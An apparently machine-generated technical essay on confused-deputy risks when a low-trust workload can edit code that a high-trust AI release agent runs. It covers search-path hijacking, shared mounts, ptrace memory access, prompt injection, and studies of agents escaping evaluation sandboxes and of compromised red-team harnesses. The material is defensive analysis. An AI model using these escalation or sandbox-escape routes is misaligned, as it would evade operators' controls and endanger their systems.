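# Confused-deputy failures when a low-trust workload can change code that a high-trust agent calls

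## The confused deputy and the case where its code can be changed

A program is a confused deputy when a less privileged party leads it to use its own authority on that party's behalf. The less privileged party usually does this through a request, such as one naming a file that the party isn't allowed to access, but it can also do it by changing code. Suppose a program cannot read a password but can edit a function that uses it, and a more privileged program later calls that function. The first program now has some control over what happens with the password, even though nobody gave it the password and no access rule failed. This matters more now that AI agents hold credentials and spend much of their time running code that other programs wrote.

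A principal is any user, process, job or agent to which a system grants permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it the unit of accountability. A permission covers what a principal may do directly to an object such as a file. Authority is broader and covers everything a principal can bring about, directly or through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives an example in which Alice has permission to read the system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. That authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the access rules, so a list of permissions will not show it.

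### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler write statistics to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. For this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

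Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every permission check correctly applied its rule. The user was allowed to run the compiler and needed no permission to type a file name. The compiler then opened the billing file, which its licence allowed because the file was in SYSX. Requiring the user to have write permission in SYSX as well would have prevented the damage, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the licence was meant to let the compiler write where its users could not.

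Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the output code was written before the directory had that name, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse only the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. A narrower licence, for the statistics file alone, would have protected the billing records but still let users overwrite the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection.

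Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, its licence and whoever ran it, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program uses automatically, without specifying which permission an action relies on. They compare it to doors that have no keys and simply open for the right person. Ordinary Unix file access works this way. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and grant permission to use it.

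He also notes that the output code was correct when it was written, and became wrong and dangerous when somebody added the licence, a new permission. The reverse can also happen, when every permission stays the same and somebody changes the code.

### A signing function that a test worker can edit

An AI agent is, roughly, a language model with tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction. The model produces text, and software called the harness runs the tool calls in that text, returns the results and calls the model again. The harness also supplies the model's context and enforces its permissions. Usage is unsettled, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors use "harness" only for the part that runs and call the part assembled beforehand a scaffold. When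 a model "calls a function", the harness makes the call, which matters for permissions because the harness is an ordinary process with an account, files and credentials. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's diagnosis to coding agents and warns that, without the discipline of capabilities, their shell commands, inherited credentials and network access all operate under a single ambient principal.

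Suppose a software project has two automated workers. A test worker runs tests on code that outsiders submit. That code may be hostile or faulty, so the project treats the worker as a low-trust workload and gives it few permissions. A high-trust release agent publishes finished versions. Before it publishes a file, it calls `sign_release`, a function that signs the file with the project's release-signing key. The signature lets users' computers check that the file came from the project and that nobody has altered it since. The key is a secret in the strict sense, something whose possession grants authority, because anyone who holds it can produce files that those computers accept as genuine. The test worker cannot read the key, but it can edit the file that contains the code of `sign_release`, perhaps because somebody let the two workers share a folder.

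The function can run in two ways. In the library form it runs inside the release agent's process, with that process's permissions. In the service form it runs as a separate process with its own permissions and its own copy of the key. The direct permissions are these:

| Principal | Signing key | Code of `sign_release` | Download site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worker | none | read and write | none |
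| Release agent, library form | read | run | publish |
| Release agent, service form | none | send requests to it | publish |
| Signing service, service form only | read | run | none |

Someone who checked only the test worker's row would conclude that the key was safe.

In the library form, the harness loads the function, which reads the key and returns a signature. The function runs in the harness's process, so edited code can do whatever the harness can do. Signing a file requires only the key, but the edited code can also publish to the download site and use any other credential within the harness's reach. This is largely true even if the harness runs the function as a separate command under the harness's account, because the command inherits the account's permissions. Miller and Shapiro make a similar point about the Unix command that copies a file, which needs to open only two files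 but runs with permission to open every file its user can.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the service form as a protected subsystem, a set of procedures and data in its own domain that outsiders can enter only at designated points. The release agent sends in a file and gets back a signature, without ever holding the key. This protects the key from callers but not from a party that can rewrite the procedures inside, because edited code in the signing service can read the key just as the original code could. The edited code does not gain permission to publish, which stays with the release agent.

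A sandbox around the test worker is not enough to prevent a confused-deputy failure. A sandbox limits what the programs inside it can reach. A container, which is a common way to build one, gives a group of processes their own view of the file system while they share the host machine's kernel. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on agents that escaped an evaluation environment describes giving each run its own container, with a shell, Python and a way to install packages, and controlling the network boundary separately. Such limits apply to what a program does while it runs inside the sandbox. If the program can write a file that an outside process later loads as code, that code runs outside the sandbox with the outside process's permissions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds a related gap when the agent itself is sandboxed, because the sandbox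 can protect the host and still let the agent misuse remote services through legitimate credentials.

The same OpenAI report describes a real instance of added code taking on a service's identity. Agents installed plugins on a package server, and the plugins ran commands as the server's own user. However, the agents had first gained administrator access.

### Disclosure, misuse and false results

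An edited `sign_release` can do three kinds of harm, and they call for different repairs.

The changed function can disclose the key if it can put a copy somewhere that the test worker or its controller can read, such as a shared file, a log or a network connection. Restoring the original function afterwards does not help much, because the key is already out. Miller and Shapiro distinguish objects that a system guards by permission from data, which is limited only by who knows it, and a private key is one of their examples of data. The project has to replace the key and get every user's computer to stop trusting the old one.

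The edited function can also misuse the key without copying it. When the release agent requests one signature, the function also signs a file that the test worker chose. In the library form, it can publish that file as well. The test worker never learns the key, so a search for leaked secrets would find nothing. Restoring the function prevents further misuse, but signatures the edited version has already made stay valid until the project revokes them.

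The third harm is that the function returns a false result and the release agent acts on it. This requires neither the key nor any special permission. For example, the function might return success without having signed anything, and the agent would then withdraw the old version and announce a new one that users' computers will reject. Anthropic's engineering guidance on testing agents distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, what a function returns can differ from what it did. The service form protects least against this harm because the release agent uses its own permissions when it acts on the result, however few the signing service has.

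### How this differs from a misleading request

Recent work on AI agents mostly treats the confused deputy as a problem of requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent delegates to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

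In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why such text works. A language model processes its instructions and the material it is reading as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

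When the code has been edited, the request to the agent can still be proper. The project's maintainers ask for a release, and the agent picks the right file and calls the right function, all before the model has read anything the test worker wrote. Even a model that never obeyed planted instructions would make the call. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. This rule would protect the inbox agent but not the release agent, which has read nothing from the test worker when it calls the function. After the call, the edited code can also plant instructions, because the function's result enters the model's context and can carry text meant to steer the model.

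A misleading request also has a more limited reach than edited code, because it can obtain only what the agent's tools can do. David C describes the worst case as giving the attacker direct access to those tools. If `sign_release` runs as a service with no operation that returns the key, no request can extract the key, though a misleading one may well get the wrong file signed. Someone who can edit the function can add that operation, and is then limited only by the permissions of the process. However, the project can repair edited code by revoking the test worker's write access to the file and restoring the function, while nobody has a comparably definite repair for the model's confusion.

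Under a strict definition, the edited function may not count as a confused-deputy case. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. The test worker fails the third condition because it sends the release agent nothing. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also begins with an authenticated user who sets the agent a task, such as an employee without access to the personnel database who asks for everyone's salary. Miller and colleagues more loosely define a deputy as confused if someone has manipulated it into using its authority inappropriately, which fits edited code well enough. Their definition seems more useful here, since a privilege ends up serving a party that lacks it whether that party sends a request or edits the code.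 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) already extends the request-based idea to a variant in which an agent without permission configures and launches another agent to take the forbidden action.

Hardy notes in a parenthesis that people who run a program yield their authority to it, which is how a Trojan horse works. He calls this the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. In the library form, the release agent is like a Tymshare customer running a compiler that somebody else has rewritten.

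## When permission to change code gives the authority of whoever runs it

Someone who rewrites a program can gain the authority of whoever runs it next. If that authority includes permission to rewrite other programs, they can also gain the authority of whoever runs those. Finding out how far the test worker can reach therefore requires tracing who can change each program and who runs it, because the worker's own permissions and the list of files it can edit don't show this.

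### Following the chain

The extended authority of a principal p is the authority that the system grants p directly, plus the extended authority of every principal that runs something p can change. Formally, let A(p) be p's direct authority, let W(p,o) mean that p can change the object o, and let X(q,o) mean that q runs o. The extended authority E(p) is then the smallest set that contains A(p) and every E(q) for which some o satisfies both W(p,o) and X(q,o).

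The word "smallest" matters when two jobs can change each other's code. Without it, one could add any right to both sets and justify it by saying that each job inherits it from the other. One can work out E(p) by hand by drawing an arrow from one principal to another wherever the first can change something that the second runs, then following the arrows from p as far as they lead and collecting the A of every principal on the way, including p.

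Suppose the project has revoked its test worker's permission to edit `sign_release`. The worker can still write to a folder of helper scripts, because new tests sometimes need new helpers. A build job loads the same helpers when it compiles the project, and it also installs the release tools, including `sign_release`. The release agent runs `sign_release` in the library form.

| Principal | Direct authority, A | Can change | Runs |
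|---|---|---|---|
| Test worker | report test results | helper scripts | submitted tests |
| Build job | store builds | `sign_release` | helper scripts |
| Release agent | use the signing key, publish | nothing that others run | `sign_release` |

Neither write permission looks alarming. The worker can write to some scripts, but the job that runs them has no access to the key. The build job can replace the signing function, but installing it is part of the job's purpose, and the project trusts the job. The calculation is easiest from the far end:

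- E(release agent) = {signing key, publish}
- E(build job) = {store builds} ∪ E(release agent) = {store builds, signing key, publish}
- E(test worker) = {report results} ∪ E(build job) = {report results, store builds, signing key, publish}

The worker reaches the key in two steps. It changes a helper that the build job runs, and this makes the build job install an altered `sign_release`, which the release agent then runs. The table should also include the outsiders who submit tests. The worker runs their tests, so an anonymous contributor also has everything in E(test worker). If a low-trust workload runs code that anyone may write, its E should contain only what the project would be willing to give to anyone.

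If the project makes the helper folder read-only for the worker, E(test worker) shrinks to {report results}. E(build job) doesn't change, so the worker can reach the key again as soon as somebody gives it another way to change what the build job runs. If the project instead leaves the folder writable and has a maintainer install `sign_release` by hand, E(build job) is {store builds} and E(test worker) is {report results, store builds}. Neither can reach the key, but the worker can still tamper with builds, which may be bad enough. People who install the software run those builds, so the worker can also reach their computers without anybody touching the signing function, but the analysis shows this only if the list of principals includes those people.

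### Why E(p) is an upper bound

E(p) is an upper bound on what p can gain by changing code, and the real gain is often smaller. If a maintainer has to approve p's changes, p gains E(q) only when the maintainer fails to catch a harmful one. p gains nothing from changing an object that q has permission to run but never calls, or one that q copied before the change if q runs the copy. If q switches off most of its permissions before the call, p can gain only those left on.

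Leaving out such arrows seems reasonable for a reviewed change, provided the reviewer sees the code that will actually run. It is riskier for code that nobody calls, because somebody may add a call later without checking who can write to the file. Hardy's output code became dangerous in a similar way, because somebody added a permission elsewhere.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) propose *Conflux*, a system for deciding which of an AI agent's actions may go ahead. Their test of a program that evaluates such defences gives a small illustration of how a cautious bound can overstate risk. In twelve of the twenty test tasks, safety depended on code that a later, nested run would execute. When the evaluator could not examine that code, it had to assume the worst about all twelve. When it could, it found that seven were safe and five had an unsafe branch. These proportions don't generalise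 beyond the test, because the researchers chose the tasks and put a deliberate bug in the nested defence. However, E(p) has the same limitation as the evaluator that could not examine the nested code.

The bound also covers only one kind of gain. It excludes gains from misleading requests, and it assumes that W and X do not change.

### What the library form and the service form add

In the library form, whoever edits `sign_release` gains all of E(release agent). In the service form, the arrow leads instead to the signing service, whose only direct authority is the key. Using the service form in the two-step example removes "publish" from E(test worker), leaving {report results, store builds, signing key}.

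That makes the service form look better than it is, because the release agent sends data to the service and acts on the response, and neither of these appears in the service's own permissions.

The agent sends the service at least the file to be signed, before that file is public. If the file fixes an unannounced flaw, seeing it early is very useful to an attacker. If the agent also attaches its own credential, perhaps to prove its identity, the edited service may be able to use that credential elsewhere. Every argument the agent passes can add to what the service's editor gains, and a table of permissions usually won't show this.

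The result matters even more, and how much depends on what the agent does with it. If the service returns only a signature, and the agent checks it against the file it already holds, an edited service can delay or block the release but cannot change what the agent publishes. If the service returns a complete signed file and the agent publishes that, the edited service determines what goes on the download site. Anyone who can edit the service can then in effect publish, though only when the agent asks for a signature. If the result goes into a language model's context, the possible gain extends to anything that text can get the model to do with its tools.

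In the service form, the editor gains the service's authority, access to the arguments, and influence over what the caller does based on the answer. The editor in the library form already has everything the caller has, so the arguments and the result add nothing.

### What three older models prove

Computer scientists studied chains like this in the 1970s. They worked out when such a chain can exist, when an algorithm can find it, and how to forbid it.

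K. J. Biba's integrity model prevents a program from gaining authority by changing code that a more trusted program runs. The model appeared in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and file has an integrity level that expresses how far one may rely on it. Under the strict policy, a program may not write to anything above its own level or read anything below it. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read lower material, but its own level then drops to match. Under either policy, integrity can stay the same or fall along a chain of reads and writes, but it can never rise, however the programs in the chain behave.

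Running code counts as reading it here. If the test worker is at a low level, the build job in the middle, and the release agent and `sign_release` at the top, the build job cannot install `sign_release`, because that would be writing upwards. Raising the build job to the top would let it install `sign_release`, but the strict policy would then stop the job from loading low-level helper scripts and the worker from writing high-level ones. The low-water-mark policy would let the build job load a low-level helper, but the job would then drop to the worker's level and could no longer install `sign_release`.

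This works without anyone calculating E(p). But a project that accepts code from outsiders eventually has to raise some of it to a higher level, and these rules never do that, so a trusted reviewer has to act outside them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt mention that LOMAC, which brought the low-water-mark rule to ordinary operating systems, exposed the same tension between usefulness and security.

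The take-grant model is closer to the calculation itself. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes it as representing a system by a graph whose arrows are labelled with rights. A party with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and a party with a "grant" right can pass its own rights to the other. Active parties can also create new objects and give up rights.

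One theorem gives the exact conditions under which a party can ever acquire a certain right if everyone cooperates. A second gives the conditions for theft, in which a party acquires a right it did not have and none of the original holders grants that right to anybody. Roughly, a thief can succeed if and only if it can obtain a take right over someone who holds the right it wants. An algorithm can check either set of conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if the parties can create unlimited new objects.

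In the library form, permission to change code is much like a take right over whoever runs the code. The test worker has a take right over the build job, and the build job has one over the release agent. The worker takes the build job's right over the release agent, then uses it to take the key. This meets the conditions for theft because the release agent never granted anything. E(p) is everything that p can collect along a chain of take rights. The correspondence is imperfect because a take right works at once, while edited code has no effect until somebody runs it.

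Bishop also uses separate rules for the transfer of rights and the transfer of information. This distinction helps analyze the case where the edited function discloses the key. Suppose the release agent can write to a log that the test worker can read. One of Bishop's rules then lets the worker receive information from the agent, and another lets it learn through the agent whatever the agent can read, including the key, without any change in permissions. The model treats every possible flow of information as having happened. That is too pessimistic for the original release agent, which doesn't write keys to logs, but about right for an agent running the worker's code.

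Permissions change over time. The owner of a file can let others write to it, and a job may be able to start new jobs and give them rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models such systems with a table of permissions that has a row for every subject (an active party, such as a process) and a column for every object. Commands check for certain rights and, if they are present, add or remove rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. The safety question is whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands can put a certain right in a cell that did not have it.

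They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every starting table. To do so, they showed how to build a set of permissions that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A line of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape, and rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary machine will reach it.

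This result doesn't rule out analysing a particular project. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they admit that such systems are not very realistic. If commands cannot create anything, whether a right can leak becomes decidable, but deciding it probably still takes exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, one in the analysis of single-operation systems and the other in the step from asking whether a right can leak anywhere to asking whether it can leak to one particular object. The question about one object is closer to what someone worried about a signing key wants to know. They corrected the proof for single-operation systems, and a new argument showed that the question about one object is also undecidable.

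A project can get a usable but approximate answer by adding every permission that any rule could ever add, never removing one, and treating all the jobs that anyone might create as a single job. The table can then only fill up, so the process ends. The extra permissions cannot hide a real path, because commands in the model can test whether a right is present but not whether it is absent. The result is another upper bound, which now accounts for changing permissions.

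Before running the safety test, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the subjects trusted not to pass the right on, since otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe". When code can change, a subject should count as reliable only if everyone who can change the code it runs is reliable too. If the build job can rewrite the release agent's signing function, the agent is only as reliable as the build job. Deleting the agent would then make the test miss the build job's path to the key.

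### Is it still a confused deputy?

What people call the failure affects which repairs they look for and which attacks they claim a defence covers, but it doesn't change any of these calculations.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, has separate entries for the kinds of flaw in Hardy's case and in the edited function. Its confused-deputy entry describes a program that forwards a request without properly preserving the request's origin. Another entry covers programs that load code from outside the sphere of control their designers intended, and a third covers critical files whose permissions let unintended parties read or change them. An edited `sign_release` fits these last two entries quite well, but Hardy's compiler fits neither, because nobody had altered it and its users had no permission to write to the billing file.

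These entries point to better repairs than Tymshare's system call for choosing between two authorities. That call helps a compiler written to choose correctly, but an edited function would choose whichever authority suited its editor. The entry on file permissions, however, is about whether the wrong party can change a single resource. In the two-step example, the worker was supposed to write helpers and the build job was supposed to install `sign_release`, so a file-by-file audit could find nothing wrong with either.

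Definitions of a confused deputy for AI agents differ on whose permissions count. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses those of the authenticated user who set the task, so an agent is a confused deputy if it uses access that this user lacks. The test worker set no task, and the maintainers who did are entitled to a release, so the agent is not a confused deputy under this definition. The framework has a separate class for tampered tools. Its example is a shopping agent that places a proper order through a compromised function, which sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

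The framework relies on the false confirmation to reveal the problem, since it enters the record of the agent's actions and observations and leads the agent away from the user's objective. This works less well for a function that misuses the key but returns a valid signature, because the agent's record will be the same as if the function had not been tampered with. The framework's threat model also excludes attackers who modify code directly, even though it has a class for tampered tools. Its open problems include harmless steps that cause harm in combination, such as copying a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opening that folder to everyone. The two-step path to the key is a problem of this kind.

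*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs. Calling `sign_release` is part of that minimum, whoever wrote the function, so it would not count as escalation. The paper uses "confused deputy" for instructions that one agent sends to another. It reports that no attack in its benchmarks succeeded against its defence, but it assumes that tools come from a trusted source, so the result does not cover edited tools.

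Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define an action as escalating privilege if any principal that influenced it lacks permission for that action when it happens. This is the definition that covers someone who writes code but never makes a request. The test worker wrote code that the signature depends on, and it has no permission to sign. Applying the definition here requires counting the function's code as an influence on the action, whereas the paper's examples are mostly text that a model reads. The formal definition seems broad enough for this, because it includes anything that affects the control of the run.

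They also prove that some defences cannot work however good the model is. A model can receive exactly the same text in two runs, written by a trusted person in one and by an attacker in the other. A deterministic defence based only on the user's request and the model's input must give the same answer both times, so it is wrong once. The argument also applies to edited code, perhaps more strongly, because the release agent receives the same function name and makes the same call whether or not the worker has changed the file.

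Their guarantee covers fewer cases than their definition. It requires an accurate record of everyone who influenced the action, and it doesn't apply if an attacker has compromised the software that carries the action out. In the library form, the edited code runs inside that software and makes the second signature without going through the check. The system could stop the attack only if its record showed, before the call, that the worker had written part of `sign_release`.

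Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also compared three rules for whose permissions to check, using 351 artificial cases of delegated work. A secure system could complete the task in 208 of these cases and should block another 95. The remaining 48 were open to escalation.

| Whose permissions the rule checks | Legitimate tasks refused | Vulnerable cases let through |
|---|---|---|
| The requester only | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
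| Everyone who may have written something | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The cases involved no language model and no edited code. The perfect score in the last row is also partly due to the study's design, since the researchers judged vulnerability by the same standard that the rule enforces. Still, the middle row fairly represents E(p), which is based on who could have changed the code and so raises some false alarms. Knowing who actually changed the code would remove those false alarms, but that requires a record that the worker cannot alter.

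Even with such a record, a rule that counts every influence would stop an ordinary software project's release agent from ever publishing anything, because most people who contribute to the release tool or the libraries it uses have no permission to publish releases. The project would want to stop counting a contributor once a maintainer has reviewed their work, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave open when a system may safely allow that.

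## Writable files, mounts and process memory on one machine

Calculating E(p) requires knowing who can change what, and file permissions give only part of that information. A program usually loads code by name, and the system looks for a file with that name. The test worker can therefore change what the release agent runs by editing the file, replacing it, or getting the system to look somewhere else. It may also be able to alter the function after the release agent loads it into memory.

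### How a program finds its code

Suppose the release agent's harness is written in Python, and `sign_release` is in a module, which is a file of code that other programs load by name. According to Python's *The initialization of the sys.path module search path*, Python first looks in the folder that contains the script it is running. It then tries any folders listed in PYTHONPATH, followed by the standard library and the folders for installed packages. PYTHONPATH is an environment variable, a named setting that a process normally receives from whatever started it. Python loads the first match it finds, so the test worker can change the result from several places:

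| What the test worker can write to | What the release agent gets when it next loads the module |
|---|---|
| The module's file | The edited code |
| The folder that contains the file | Whatever file the worker has put there under the same name |
| A folder that Python searches earlier | The worker's file of that name, while the genuine one stays untouched |
| The setting that lists the folders | A file from a folder that the worker chose |

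An audit of the permissions on the module's file would catch only the first of these. On Unix-like systems, permission to write to a folder includes permission to add, remove and rename the files in it, so someone can replace a file that they aren't allowed to edit. (Administrators can mark a folder so that users can remove only their own files, which is how shared temporary folders work.) Someone who can rename a parent folder can likewise put a different one in its place. E(p) is an upper bound only if W(p,o) means that p can change what another principal gets when it asks for o.

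A low-trust workload can easily get an earlier place on the search path by accident. When Python runs a short command instead of a script, it searches the current folder first, and AI agents often run short commands inside a project's folder. If the test worker can write to that folder, its files take precedence even over the standard library. An installation can avoid this by fixing the whole search path in a file beside the Python program. Python then also ignores the environment variables, but anyone who can write to that file controls the path.

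A running process normally keeps the code it has already loaded, so an edit to `sign_release` takes effect only when the release agent next loads the module. If the agent has already loaded the edited version, the project has to restart the agent as well as restore the file.

### A scheduled job that runs a user's script

The simplest precedent for the edited function is a scheduled job on a Unix machine. An administrator sets up a nightly job that runs a script under the administrator's account, but an ordinary user can write to the script. If the user edits it, the next run carries out the changes with all of the administrator's permissions. The user doesn't need to know the administrator's password or send the job a request.

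This is the library form of `sign_release`, and the user gains authority in the same way. The repair also starts the same way, because the administrator can take ownership of the script and its folder. If the job instead checks the script just before running it, the user can swap the file in the short gap between the check and the run.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. The release agent hands over an unpublished file and acts on the result, but a nightly job usually doesn't pass the script anything valuable or base a decision on its output. Hardly anyone would defend letting users edit an administrator's script, but a test worker may have a good reason to write to a shared folder that the release agent happens to search.

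A vulnerability reported in 2024 involved a search path rather than a writable script. Ubuntu Server includes needrestart, which looks for processes still using old copies of libraries after an update. It runs as root, the administrator account, whenever someone installs or upgrades packages and during automatic upgrades. In an advisory published by Openwall (2024), Qualys reported that an unprivileged user could make needrestart run Python with a search path (PYTHONPATH) the user had chosen. Python then loaded the user's code as root. Because Ubuntu Server upgrades packages automatically, this could happen without anyone else doing anything.

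The user did not need to modify needrestart, Python or any library the administrator had installed, so an audit of those files would have found nothing wrong. *CVE-2024-48990* (2024), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and classes it as an uncontrolled search path. Ubuntu (2024) issued fixed packages for five releases and, as a stopgap, advised administrators to turn off needrestart's scanning of programs written in languages such as Python.

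### Why the dynamic loader ignores some settings

For compiled programs, the dynamic loader does a similar search for shared libraries, which are files of compiled functions that many programs use. The Linux manual page *ld.so(8)* lists where it looks, including folders written into the program itself, folders listed in the variable LD_LIBRARY_PATH, a cache of known libraries and the standard system folders. Another variable, LD_PRELOAD, lists libraries to load before all others. A preloaded library can replace a single function and leave the rest unchanged, which would suit an attacker targeting `sign_release`.

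Environment variables that control which libraries the loader adds to a program are useful for debugging, and they give a user no extra authority over a program that runs with that user's own permissions. They become dangerous with set-user-ID programs, which run with the permissions of the file's owner. Such a program might let ordinary users change their own passwords in a file that only the administrator can write to. The user starts the program and controls its environment variables. If the loader applied them, the user could load their own library into a process with the administrator's permissions.

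In these cases, the loader switches to what the manual calls secure-execution mode. It ignores LD_LIBRARY_PATH and restricts LD_PRELOAD to specially marked libraries in the standard folders. It also removes these variables from the environment before the program starts.

This mode exists because a party with less authority than a program shouldn't choose the program's code, and the same principle applies to `sign_release`. However, the loader can enforce it only when it can detect that the program has gained privileges. According to the manual, the mode comes on when a process's real and effective user or group IDs differ, when a non-root user runs a program that confers extra privileges, or when a Linux security module turns it on. A release agent that starts under its own account with its usual permissions meets neither of the first two conditions. Unless a security module turns the mode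 on, the loader will follow whatever settings the agent receives, even if the test worker wrote the file they came from.

A project could configure a security module to turn the mode on for its release agent, but the mode would affect only the settings. If the test worker can write to a library in a folder that the loader still searches, the loader will load the altered library. The mode would not have helped with needrestart either, because the manual does not list PYTHONPATH among the variables that the mode removes.

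### One folder in two containers

Whoever sets up a container can mount (attach) folders from elsewhere to it. A bind mount makes a folder on the host machine appear inside the container. If two containers mount the same folder, its path may differ between them, but they share the same files, so a change made in one container appears in the other.

People share files between workloads on purpose. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, provides volumes to let containers share files and to keep files that would otherwise disappear when a container restarts.

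If the test worker and the release agent share a writable folder of code, the boundary between their containers does not protect the agent. The worker changes the code through a path in its own container, and the agent loads it through a path in its own. Both actions are allowed, so the kernel has nothing to block. Docker's *Bind mounts* documentation warns that bind mounts are writable by default and can let a container affect other processes on the host.

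A read-only mount prevents a container from changing files through that mount, but other containers or host processes may still be able to change them. If the project mounts the tools folder read-only for the release agent and writable for the test worker, the agent cannot alter its own tools but will run whatever the worker puts there. The project has to block writes from the worker and from any other container or host process that shouldn't change the tools.

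A read-only mount can also leave other storage mounted inside it writable. This was the default in Kubernetes, so a container that could not write to a folder could still change files on a network drive attached beneath it (Kubernetes, 2024). Version 1.30 added an option that makes everything under the folder read-only too.

### Access to another process's memory

The test worker may not need to change any file if it can change the release agent's memory. Debuggers on Linux do this legitimately through an interface called ptrace, which lets them attach to another process, pause it, and read or alter its memory. Under the classic ptrace rules, a process could attach to almost any other process running under the same user account.

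If the test worker and the release agent share an account, those rules let the worker copy the key from the agent's memory or alter the function loaded there. Comparing the `sign_release` file with the original would show no difference. Restarting the agent would remove the alteration, but the worker would still have any key it had copied. Memory access is closer to a "take" right in the take-grant model than permission to edit code is, because it works immediately. It also weakens the service form, since the worker can read the key from the memory of a signing service that runs under the worker's account.

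According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page, attackers were already using this interface to hijack login sessions and inject code. Yama is a security module that restricts attaching, at one of four levels:

| Level | Who may attach to a process |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process under the same account, with exceptions for targets that have opted out or changed privileges |
| 1 | Its ancestors under the same account, or a debugger that the process has named |
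| 2 | Only processes with a special debugging privilege |
| 3 | Nobody, and nobody can change the setting back while the machine is running |

The special privilege also overrides level 1. Such privileges are "capabilities" in Linux terminology, but not in Hardy's sense, because they don't refer to a particular object.

Level 1 suits an agent that starts its own workers, since the agent can inspect a worker but the worker cannot attach to the agent. A process can also opt out of being debugged. ssh-agent, which holds login keys, does this, and a signing service could too. A process can instead loosen the restriction by naming a debugger or by allowing any process that meets the other rules, even one in a different process namespace.

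Restricting the debugger does not protect the agent's files, which a worker that shares the agent's account can usually edit. The restriction therefore achieves little unless the worker and agent have separate accounts or something else blocks the worker's access to those files.

A process namespace determines which processes a container can see. Each container normally has its own, but Kubernetes can share one among the containers in a pod, a group that runs together on one machine. *KEP-495*, a Kubernetes design proposal, gives practical reasons for sharing, such as making faults easier to investigate and letting a helper container signal a program after moving its logs.

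According to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, containers that share a process namespace can see each other's processes, including any passwords in their arguments or environment variables. They can also reach each other's files through a link that Linux provides for every process. Only ordinary Unix permissions protect this information and these files, and they offer little protection if both containers run as root, as many do. So even if the tools folder is left out of the test worker's mounts, the worker may be able to reach it through the release agent's process.

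### Twelve harnesses and their workers

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 open-source harnesses for weaknesses like these. The harnesses run AI agents that test the security of computer systems by attacking them. Most have an orchestrator, which runs the model's loop and usually holds the credentials, and a worker, which runs the commands the model issues. The worker is the low-trust workload because it handles material from the system being tested, and the orchestrator is the high-trust side.

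In the study's threat model, the attacker controls only the system under test and knows nothing about the agent's operator or which harness they use. The researchers tested whether that attacker could take over the operator's machine. They gave the harnesses favourable conditions by turning on optional sandboxes and other protections, changing default passwords and assuming that operators reset the worker's container after each test.

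The attacker's code ran in the worker in 97.8 per cent of trials, which covered six models and reconstructions of ten of the harnesses. The researchers conclude that a harness should treat its worker as hostile from the start.

They compromised the host in 10 of the 12 cases. Three of these harnesses had no operating-system sandbox, so code in the worker was already running on the operator's machine. In a fourth, RedAmon, they started their own container with access to the host's network but did not get full control. According to the paper's text, the attacker could run any code on the host in eight cases, but the summary table shows nine. The difference is probably PentestGPT, which the table counts even though the paper's list of escapes gives no route to the host for it.

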